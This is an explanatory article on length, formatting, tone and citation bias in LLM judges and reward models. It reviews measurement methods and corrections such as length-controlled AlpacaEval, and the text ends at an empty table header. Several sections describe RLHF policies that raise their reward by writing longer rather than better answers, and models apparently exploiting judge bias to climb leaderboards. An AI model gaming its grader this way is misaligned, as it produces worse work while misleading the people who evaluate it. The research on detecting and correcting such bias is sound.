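# Correcting length and style bias in LLM judges and reward models

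## What are LLM judges and reward models, and why do they favour long answers?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's answer or to choose the better of two. A reward model is a language model trained to give an answer a single number estimating how much a person would like it. People mostly use judges to compare finished models, and mostly use reward models in training, where the model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce answers that score well. Both tend to give long answers more credit than their content deserves, which researchers call length bias or verbosity bias.

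A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but an open-ended request, such as one for a blog post about Hawaii, has many acceptable replies. People can compare these replies, but that takes time and money, so developers turned to automatic graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could stand in for human raters. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

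### How an answer gets its score

A judge can work in two main ways. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In single-answer grading, the judge receives one answer and returns a score, say from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison becomes harder to scale as models are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grades can miss small differences and may shift if the judge model changes. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that judges match human verdicts more closely when comparing pairs than when scoring single answers.

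A reward model starts from preference data: a large set of records, each holding a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that a rater preferred. Training has to turn those choices into scores, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

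Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.002 to the score for every token (a word or a piece of one). If two answers are equally good but one is 500 tokens longer, the longer one scores a full point higher, which gives it a 73% predicted chance of winning. With 100 extra tokens, the advantage is 0.2 points and the predicted chance is 55%, a bias too small to notice by looking at a few pairs.

The effect of that small slope depends on how developers use the scores. The simplest use is best-of-N, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes as sampling N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The slope has a larger effect here than the 55% suggests, because best-of-N keeps the top-scoring answer however small its lead. Among sixteen answers of equal quality, it always keeps the longest.

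In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm, often PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one can train the policy directly on the preference pairs, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The policy then carries an implicit reward, which is how much more probable it makes an answer than the starting model did. DPO removes one place where a length bias could form, but the policy still learns from the same pairs.

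### When length is a merit

A grader is biased when a feature of an answer affects its score more than quality warrants. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a grader that favours them is biased only if it does so more than their quality justifies.

A correlation between a grader's scores and answer length proves little about bias by itself, because some prompts need long answers. "No, it is 7 times 13" fully answers whether 91 is a prime number. Three hundred more words on the history of primes would only make the answer harder to find, so a grader that scores the longer version higher is wrong. But a good beginner's tutorial on tracking changes to a file with the program Git needs installation steps, commands and the errors a beginner will probably meet. These don't fit in forty words, so a grader that scores a longer tutorial higher is usually right.

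Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) argue in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that a fair grader should take verbosity into account, unlike gender or race, which a fair decision ignores. Recent judges do seem able to recognise when extra length is useful. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges compared complete answers with truncated ones and chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. More generally, most of these judges leaned towards longer answers, and one, Claude Sonnet 4, leaned towards shorter ones. A correction that deducted points for every extra word would counter the general preference for longer answers, but it would also spoil sound verdicts in favour of complete ones.

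The best length is also partly a matter of taste, which no correction can settle. The appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says that a shorter or longer summary might be better depending on how one weighs conciseness against coverage.

### Where the bias comes from

Some of the preference for long answers comes from human raters. The models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* wrote longer summaries than the human reference texts because raters preferred them that way. To guard against the same preference, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked raters which summary made better use of its token budget, imagining that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a budget of 200. Under that instruction, length had no significant effect on quality ratings, which suggests that the preference depends a good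 deal on what raters think they are rating. Voters on public comparison sites get no such instruction. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers before voting, or may go by length, tone or formatting, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

The second source of the bias is the data. In natural writing, people with more to say write more, so content and length rise together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, argue that ordinary preference pairs therefore don't show whether the rater preferred an answer for its content or its length. When a long, thorough answer beats a short, thin one, thoroughness and length explain the label equally well, but length is much easier to compute.

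The imbalance in the data can be mild. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the preferred answer was also the longer one in 56%, 60% and 63% of comparisons in three datasets. Always choosing the longer answer is therefore a poor way to pick good ones. But the reward models they trained on those datasets were only 61.5%, 70% and 80% accurate, so this rule alone would have achieved between 44% and 50% of the models' improvement over chance. The models' scores also rose with length, with an average correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt.

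*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference for list formatting in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

Training then strengthens the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible, then had both people and reward models choose between the versions. Averaged over the five features, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and the choice), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

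Singhal and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how their reward models behaved during training. The models stayed near zero confidence on most pairs of answers and learned little from them. The pairs on which they became confident were largely those where the rater had preferred the longer answer. When a model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher although the rater preferred the shorter one. The models may have learned from a minority of easy examples to favour longer answers across the whole dataset.

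The last step is to optimise the policy against the reward model. Gao and colleagues studied this step using a large reward model in place of the human rater and smaller ones trained to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Their experiment did not single out length, but optimisation can push a policy towards any feature that the reward model overvalues, and adding words is about the easiest change a policy can make.

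### How much of the gain was length

Earlier work had noticed that answers grow longer under RLHF, but had mostly treated the growth as a side effect. *A Long Way to Go* made it hard to dismiss. Singhal and colleagues ran standard RLHF on Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, using three datasets: WebGPT, which has human votes on answers to general questions; Stack, which has technical questions with upvotes as labels; and RLCD, which has dialogues in which a model wrote both the good reply and the deliberately worse one.

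Rewards and answer length both rose on all three datasets. To separate the two, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If training had taught the policy to write better answers of a given length, rewards would have risen within the bands. On WebGPT, almost none of the increase in reward came from within the bands.

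| Dataset | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward model | Win rate, length as the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length, which left the policy little room to make them longer.

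The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close the answer came to a target length. The resulting policy beat the untrained starting model about as often as the policy trained on a real reward model did.

The raters here were language models, which may have had a length bias of their own. The researchers raise this concern themselves, and one of their baselines helps address it. They sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. So the raters were not just counting words, and training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the cause is the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive padding and may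 push the policy towards fuller description instead. If that is right, some of the extra length was real content. Even so, the reward models had learned from tens of thousands of preferences and did no better than a simple measure of length.

### Judges compared with people

Saito and colleagues tested whether LLM judges also favour longer answers. They had Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in pairs. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so this alone doesn't show bias. They then compared judges' choices with people's choices in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. The judges mostly agreed with people when people had chosen the longer reply, but agreement was low when people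 had chosen the shorter one.

One measure of length bias is the judge's error rate on pairs where people chose the shorter answer, minus its error rate on pairs where people chose the longer one. Zero means no length bias, and a negative value means a bias towards shorter answers. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 0.428.

These figures should be read with care because the human raters also favoured longer replies. If people picked the longer answer 60% of the time regardless of content, a second rater would contradict the first in 60% of the cases where the first chose the shorter answer and in 40% of the cases where the first chose the longer one. The difference gives a score of 0.2. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 is therefore probably a preference for length that it shares with people. Saito and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned to choose longer answers by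 imitating human choices.

This result shows that GPT-4 still favoured longer answers in ordinary prose, though it had looked nearly immune in an earlier test. Zheng and colleagues had padded 23 list answers by putting a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in only 9%. GPT-4 was good at catching such crude repetition, but longer answers in ordinary prose don't plainly repeat themselves. All of these models are now old, and the numbers are of historical interest only.

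### Why it matters, and the relatives of length bias

Length bias makes a leaderboard rank the wordier of two equally good models higher. This happens whether the rankings come from LLM judges or from public votes, as on Chatbot Arena, where users put one question to two anonymous models and pick the reply they prefer. A developer can therefore raise a model's rank by making its answers longer, which is easier than improving them.

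During training, a reward model's bias changes what the model writes. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a user asks for a sentence that applies the saying "a stitch in time saves nine". Before reward training, the model wrote one sentence that included the saying. After training against an ordinary reward model, it wrote a longer sentence about car repairs and then added the saying as a separate exclamation. The reply was longer but met the request less well. If the judge in the final evaluation shares the reward model's bias, this sort of decline will be scored as an improvement.

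Length is the easiest of these features to count. Style bias is a broader term for favouring an answer because of its formatting, tone or polish when the content is the same. Confidence bias means rewarding an assured tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists it among the known faults of judges, without measuring it, and gives the example of a flat assertion that outscores a hedged but more accurate reply. Citation bias means rewarding the presence of references, whether or not they support the claim. Each of these features often accompanies good work but is also easy to add to poor work.

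The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested mostly shared people's preference for lists. They disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that differed in list formatting, but on more than half of those that differed in jargon or vagueness.

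## How is a bias measured apart from real quality, and how large is it now?

Researchers can't directly observe how much of a grader's preference for long answers is bias, because answers to open-ended requests don't come with a true quality score. Instead, they either look for patterns across existing answers or change an answer and check whether the verdict changes. The results depend heavily on the method, and some 2026 judges appear unaffected by added length in one version of a test but strongly affected by it in another.

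### Correlating scores with length

The simplest check, which Singhal and colleagues used on their reward models, needs only the scores and word counts. It shows whether the two rise together, but not why.

Suppose a grader's score is the true quality Q of an answer plus a bonus b for every unit of length L:

score = Q + b × L

A straight line fitted to the scores then has the slope

slope = b + Cov(Q, L) / Var(L)

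The last term, the covariance of quality and length divided by the variance of length, is the rate at which quality itself rises with length in that set of answers. If 100 extra words usually come with 0.3 more points of real quality, a fair grader has a slope of 0.3 per 100 words. A grader that also adds 0.2 points per 100 words for length alone has a slope of 0.5, and the 0.5 alone doesn't show how much of it is bias.

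The same problem can hide a bias. If the longer answers in a set ramble and quality falls by 0.2 points per 100 words, the biased grader has a slope of zero, so it looks fair.

Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, so their correlations aren't affected by some prompts, such as requests for tutorials, needing longer answers than yes-or-no questions. But a longer answer to the same prompt can also be a better one, so the correlations may partly reflect real quality.

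### Padding an answer without adding content

An experimenter can break the link between length and content by deliberately lengthening an answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CALM, a set of tests built on this principle that covers twelve biases, including verbosity.

The verbosity test uses 500 mathematics and science questions with definite answers. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers of similar length, only one of which is clear and coherent. In a question about the price of a pen, for example, the worse answer gets the arithmetic right but uses slang ("boom, you got the mag price"). GPT-4-Turbo then lengthened the worse answer with redundant phrases, having been told to add no new information. The clear answer is still better, so a sound judge should keep choosing it.

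Ye and colleagues show each judge the original pair twice and the padded pair once. They then compute a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after padding, and a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge sees the original pair again.

Across the six judges tested, all models from 2024 or earlier, the robustness rate ranged from 0.884 for the open model Qwen2 to 0.977 for GPT-4o, meaning that about 2% to 12% of verdicts changed after padding. The consistency rates were all 0.97 or higher, so few of these changes were due to chance. Verdicts became less stable as the padding grew longer. Some judges favored the longer answers, while others penalized excessive length.

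Padding an answer leaves its facts unchanged but lowers its quality, because readers have to get through the filler. A judge that scores the padded version lower may therefore be right. Padding tests give clear evidence of bias when a judge rewards padding, but much weaker evidence when it penalizes padding.

The answers in these pairs also differ a lot in quality. In their other tests, Ye and colleagues found that biases had less effect on these questions than on pairs from preference data. They suggest that a bias is often too weak to overturn an obvious verdict. A slight preference for length could therefore leave all 500 verdicts unchanged but still change many verdicts where the answers are closer in quality.

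LLM judges may also spot artificial padding more easily than ordinary wordiness, as GPT-4 seems to have done in an early test by Zheng and colleagues.

### Accuracy when the longer answer is right, and when it is wrong

Another method leaves the answers unchanged and sorts the pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer is right. Saito and colleagues' measure amounts to the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 60% has a length bias of 0.25. This bias can be hard to see in the judge's overall accuracy, which is 82.5% if the longer answer is right in nine pairs out of ten.

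In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used this method on judges that compare answers to questions about pictures. They suspected that these judges were responding more to informativeness than to length, where informativeness means the explanations, facts and examples that go beyond a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without showing it the picture, and then calculated the same difference in accuracy with "more informative" in place of "longer".

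In one example, the question is what the park in a photograph is called. One answer correctly states that the picture doesn't show the name. The other gives an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, answered that the name could not be determined.

Zou and colleagues report results for four judges on two benchmarks, and informativeness bias was larger than length bias in every case. On one benchmark, GPT-4o was 59.0 percentage points more accurate when the more informative answer was right than when it was wrong, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 40.6 points more accurate. Equalising answer length reduced these gaps to 44.6 and 33.7 points. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, it removed between 17% and 39% of the informativeness bias, so correcting for length alone would leave most of it in place.

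These judges scored over 65% on the benchmark because they favor more informative answers, and the less informative answer was correct in only 32% of its pairs. Resampling the pairs to raise that share to 50% lowered their accuracy to around 55%, not much better than guessing. Removing the image lowered their accuracy on the original benchmark by less than 3 points.

Zou and colleagues reduced informativeness bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8% by having the judge first write a corrected version of the candidate answers and then compare each candidate with it. These figures may not carry over to newer or text-only judges, because most of the judges tested were models from 2024 and 2025 and the bias involves neglecting an image.

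The measure also depends on who decides which answer is right. Zou and colleagues use human choices and define the raters' bias as zero. But raters can favour longer answers too, so a judge's score may include some of the raters' bias.

Questions with checkable answers avoid this. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* partly because human raters, faced with a difficult question, may pick whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. It contains 350 pairs of answers, one objectively right and the other objectively wrong, to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, which keeps differences in style small. However, such pairs cover only questions with a checkable answer, and length bias matters most for requests without one.

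### Comparing the judge with people

For a request such as the blog post about Hawaii, people's choices are the only available measure of quality. The judge's bias is then how often it picks the answer with a given feature, minus how often people do on the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their experiment with exaggerated answers. This measure doesn't count reasonable tastes as bias, since a judge that picks bulleted instructions as often as readers do scores zero.

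The gap between the judge's rate and people's rate also leaves out any bias they share. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the judge does so 65% of the time, the gap is only 5 points, even though the judge is 15 points away from an even split.

The comparison also needs enough people, and *Judging the Judges* is weak on this point. The study compared answers formatted in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, with plain-prose versions of the same content. On 30 such pairs, people chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate.

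The people were the study's only author, Sadman Kabir Soumik, and one volunteer. Soumik excluded a second volunteer, who chose "Response 1" for every pair. The two agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. With sixty verdicts, the margin of error on the 57% is roughly 13 points either way. A judge that picks markdown 97% of the time is well outside that margin, but the evidence is weak for the judge at 73%.

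### Splitting the win rate

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits the win rate into two components to explain why judges favor longer answers. The first, desirability, doesn't depend on length and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. In the paper's controlled experiments, length affected verdicts by changing the information mass.

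This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that judges respond strongly to informativeness, but it makes the word "bias" harder to apply. The longer Git tutorial and the longer answer about 91 both have more information mass than their shorter versions, but only the tutorial deserves to win. Splitting the win rate shows how length affects the judge, but someone still has to decide whether the added information was useful.

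AdapAlpaca, an adjusted win rate from Hu and colleagues, compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer from the same length interval instead of one fixed reference. For example, it might compare a 350-word answer with a reference of 300 to 400 words rather than one of 150 words. This prevents either answer from winning because it is much longer.

Comparing answers at equal length gives a model no credit for choosing a sensible length. If it writes 300 words on whether 91 is prime, its answer is compared with one just as long, and the result doesn't reflect that one sentence would have been enough.

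### Counting only the changes that padding causes

The most recent measurements return to padding, with two repairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, start from the fact that a judge sometimes changes its verdict when it sees exactly the same prompt again. The robustness rate counts these chance changes as if padding had caused them. To remove them, the researchers define the excess:

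excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

Suppose a judge repeats 96% of its verdicts when rerun on the original pairs and 88% after padding. Its excess is 0.96 − 0.88 = 0.08, so padding changed 8 more verdicts per 100 than chance alone would.

The excess is slightly too low for an inconsistent judge, because with only two possible verdicts, two changes cancel out. Let q be the probability that padding changes a verdict and r the probability that chance does, with the two independent. The verdict on the padded pair differs from the original only if exactly one of them acts:

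1 − robustness rate = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

Chance alone gives 1 − consistency rate = r. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

excess = q(1 − 2r)

In the example, r is 0.04, so q is 0.08 / 0.92, or about 0.087. The true effect is nearly 9 verdicts in 100, compared with an excess of 8. Lukassen and colleagues also show that the excess is never larger than the true effect, even if padding and chance are not independent, as long as chance changes verdicts as often on padded pairs as on repeated ones.

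An excess can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Under this test, a judge therefore counts as biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 0.05, or at least 5 wrong reactions in 100. Applying the subtraction to the rates in *Justice or Prejudice?* gives about 2 verdicts in 100 for GPT-4o and 11 for Qwen2.

The other repair was to pad the better answer. CALM pads only the worse one, so a bias against padding pushes a judge toward the better answer, which it would have chosen anyway. Its verdict doesn't change, and it looks unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues therefore reran the test with the better answer padded, where the same bias can lead the judge to choose the worse one. They also shuffled the order of the answers, because CALM's released data always puts the better one first, and a judge that tends to pick the first answer would have looked accurate.

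### What padding does to the judges of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges, of which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o come from the original CALM study and the other five are 2026 models. They also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of system that writes no text and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Every judge saw 500 pairs with the worse answer padded and 500 with the better answer padded. The table gives the excess as verdicts changed per 100, and the share of verdicts that favoured the better answer.

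| LLM judge | Changed per 100, worse answer padded | Changed per 100, better answer padded | Accuracy, no padding | Accuracy, worse answer padded | Accuracy, better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 96% | 97% | 85% |
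| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo has the classic length bias. It chose either answer more often when that answer was padded, so its accuracy fell when the worse answer was longer and rose when the better one was. The five judges of 2026 react the other way. Padding the worse answer hardly changed their verdicts, so all five would have passed as unbiased under CALM's original design. Padding the better answer lowered their accuracy by 10 to 19 points, and all five count as biased under the researchers' rule.

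The penalty for padding may not be a bias, despite the label. The two answers in each pair differ mainly in clarity and coherence, and filler makes an answer less clear. The padded version of the good answer to the pen question remarks that the magazine is, "interestingly enough", half the price of the book, and it announces its conclusion twice. Some readers might well prefer the short answer in slang. Lukassen and colleagues had no people check the padded pairs, and they acknowledge that the rewrites may change more than the intended feature. The results show convincingly that current judges don't reward empty repetition, but not how much more they penalize it than a reader would.

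The judges' prompt includes a bias warning, a sentence that names a bias and asks the judge to resist it. This one asks judges not to let length influence them, and the prompt also lists level of detail among the things to consider. A judge following the warning could still mark an answer down for being tedious, but not purely for being long. All of the figures above come from judges that received this warning, so they don't show how the same models behave without it.

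The decision models were generally less sensitive to padding. Padding the better answer lowered their median accuracy from 99% to 94%, while the median for the 2026 LLM judges fell from 97% to 85%. Three of the eight decision models (Jev, Kev and D1) crossed the threshold for bias in that test. Clef Flash, another of the eight, was more likely to choose either answer when it was padded, as GPT-3.5 Turbo is.

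Because these models return probabilities, they also show effects too small to reverse a verdict. When the better answer was padded, the probability moved by more than 0.10 in 21% of the cases where the verdict stayed the same. Such shifts hardly matter for a leaderboard that counts wins, but if the probability serves as the reward in training, the policy can increase its reward through changes that never alter a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models.

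The judges also tended to change their verdicts on the same pairs. When padding the better answer changed one 2026 LLM judge's verdict, it changed another's 46% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict held. A majority vote among several judges would therefore remove less of the effect than if their errors were independent.

### Tone and citations

Changing an answer's tone had a larger effect than padding it. Lukassen and colleagues used 150 questions from CALM, for which GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its conclusion. The rewrites changed 29 to 38 in 100 of the 2026 LLM judges' verdicts beyond chance. The judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer had the emotional tone, but almost didn't change when the worse answer had it.

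An angry solution to an arithmetic problem is also less clear, so again some of the penalty may be deserved. The researchers point out that only rewrites that hold clarity constant could separate the effect of tone from that of clarity. In their data, some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the choice of rewrite matters a good deal.

Citation bias has also reversed. Ye and colleagues found that judges favoured answers with invented references, but in the 2026 tests only GPT-3.5 Turbo still did. The newer judges tended to favour the answer without the reference. Their median accuracy was 67% when neither answer had an invented reference, 89% when the worse answer had one, and 31% when the better answer had one.

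Distrusting a made-up source is reasonable, and some of these were implausible, including a remark about birds leaving the nest attributed to Nelson Mandela. But the rise to 89% came from judges marking down the reference, which happened to be attached to the weaker answer, rather than from better judgement. Whether judges also mark down real references will remain unknown until someone repeats the test with them.

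### Elaboration and markdown

*Judging the Judges* tested a milder kind of lengthening than redundant filler and found the familiar bias toward longer answers in some judges. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding elaboration but no new facts. The short and long versions are meant to have equal content, so the correct verdict is a tie. The length bias is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 to +1. The style bias is the share for markdown minus the share for plain prose, with each pair shown in both orders.

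The study also compared nine strategies for reducing bias. The most successful, here called the combined prompt, has the judge score five criteria and reason step by step. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The last column gives the judges' agreement with human votes on 400 comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark.

| Judge | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined prompt | Style bias, plain prompt | Agreement with people, plain → combined |
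|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | +0.40 | 65.0% → 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 | 66.0% → 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.72 | 63.5% → 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.10 | 65.0% → 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.68 | 58.0% → 69.5% |

With only 50 pairs, sampling error can move a length score by up to about 0.28 in either direction. The bias of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly real, but the negative score for Claude Sonnet 4 is compatible with no bias or a slight preference for longer answers. Also, 16 of the 50 supposed expansions were shorter than the originals. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, which gets the direction right, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer is the original rather than the expansion.

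The study's text also contradicts its own figures in places. One of its four main claims is that all the judges preferred shorter answers on the expanded pairs (a negative bias), but three scores in the table above are clearly positive, and the abstract and discussion agree with the table. Soumik mentions correcting an earlier calculation that had confused an answer's length with its position, so the claim probably predates the correction. The study also describes style bias as larger than length bias for every model, but it is slightly smaller for Llama.

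The preference for markdown is large enough to remain credible despite most of these doubts, though it depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time for mathematics questions. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards plain prose. Each of these results is based on only ten questions. Headings and lists help people follow a calculation, so some of the preference may reflect a real advantage.

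The combined prompt substantially raised agreement with people for three of the five judges. Part of the gain for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably comes from ties. Ties made up 24% of the human votes, but only 4% of these two judges' verdicts under the plain prompt. Under the combined prompt, their tie rates rose to 20% and 16% respectively. The improvement did not carry over to LLMBar, a benchmark of adversarial pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. On that benchmark, the combined prompt lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 65.3%.

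Four of the five judges also shifted towards longer answers under the combined prompt. These included two of the three judges whose agreement with people improved most clearly, and both had already favoured longer answers. The individual shifts are uncertain because there were so few pairs, but no strategy reduced length bias in all the judges. Higher agreement with people is not evidence that a judge has become less biased, because people also tend to favour longer answers and a judge can come closer to their votes by acquiring the same preference.

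### One judge's bias is a poor guide to another's

The size and direction of length bias depend on the judge. Under the plain prompt, the length scores in *Judging the Judges* range from −0.12 to +0.44. In the padding tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 13 percentage points more often when that answer was lengthened, while GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer 19 points less often when that one was lengthened.

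It is unclear whether newer models have gone from favouring longer answers to disfavouring them, because the tests used different kinds of added length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer answers in Soumik's test, for instance, and Gemini 3.8 Flash disfavoured them in Lukassen and colleagues'. But Soumik's pairs contain elaboration, while the others contain deliberate redundancy, and a careful reader might accept the first and object to the second. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same 2026 judges.

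Because of this difference, deducting a fixed amount for every extra word would make Llama 3.3-70B's scores for elaborated answers fairer, but it would add to the penalty that GPT-6.1 Sol already gives good answers that are too wordy.

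## Can scores be corrected after the judge has given them?

Researchers can correct scores without changing the judge or its prompt. They estimate from a batch of finished scores how much length or formatting contributed, then remove that contribution. Because the estimate comes from the judge's own scores, the correction can raise or lower a long answer's score, unlike a fixed deduction per word. But longer answers may also be better, so the correction may remove credit for real quality along with the bias.

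### Setting the length difference to zero

The best-known correction adjusts scores on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's probabilities. It works in log-odds: a probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), so an even chance is 0. For a tested model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, the log-odds that m wins are

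(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term is the gap in general strength between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation produces 76% of the maximum effect and a difference of two produces 96%. The third term allows for prompts that are easy or hard for the baseline.

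To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the remaining terms into a win probability for each prompt, and average those probabilities.

If the judge gives the tested model a 60% chance of winning on a prompt, the log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If φ is 0.66 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length contributes 0.66 × 0.76, or about 0.5. Subtracting that contribution leaves log-odds of −0.095, which is a win probability of about 48%.

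The corrected figure keeps these properties of a win rate: a model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and if model m beats model b 48% of the time, b beats m 52% of the time. Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

Dubois and colleagues fit φ separately for each model, so its value depends on whether that model does better on the prompts where its answers are longest relative to the baseline's. If a model's answers were longer than the baseline's by about the same amount on every prompt, the length difference would vary too little to estimate φ well, and the regression could count a length bonus as general strength.

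### How well the AlpacaEval correction works

Across 38 models, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The improvement was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also somewhat prefer long answers, so the closer match suggests that the judge's bias was stronger than theirs, but it doesn't show that the correction removed all of that bias.

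The correction changed some models' scores and rankings considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The models that fell most were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias.

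They also tested whether a developer could still raise a model's score just by asking it to write more. They prompted each model once to be as concise as possible and once to give as much detail as possible.

| Tested model | Win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
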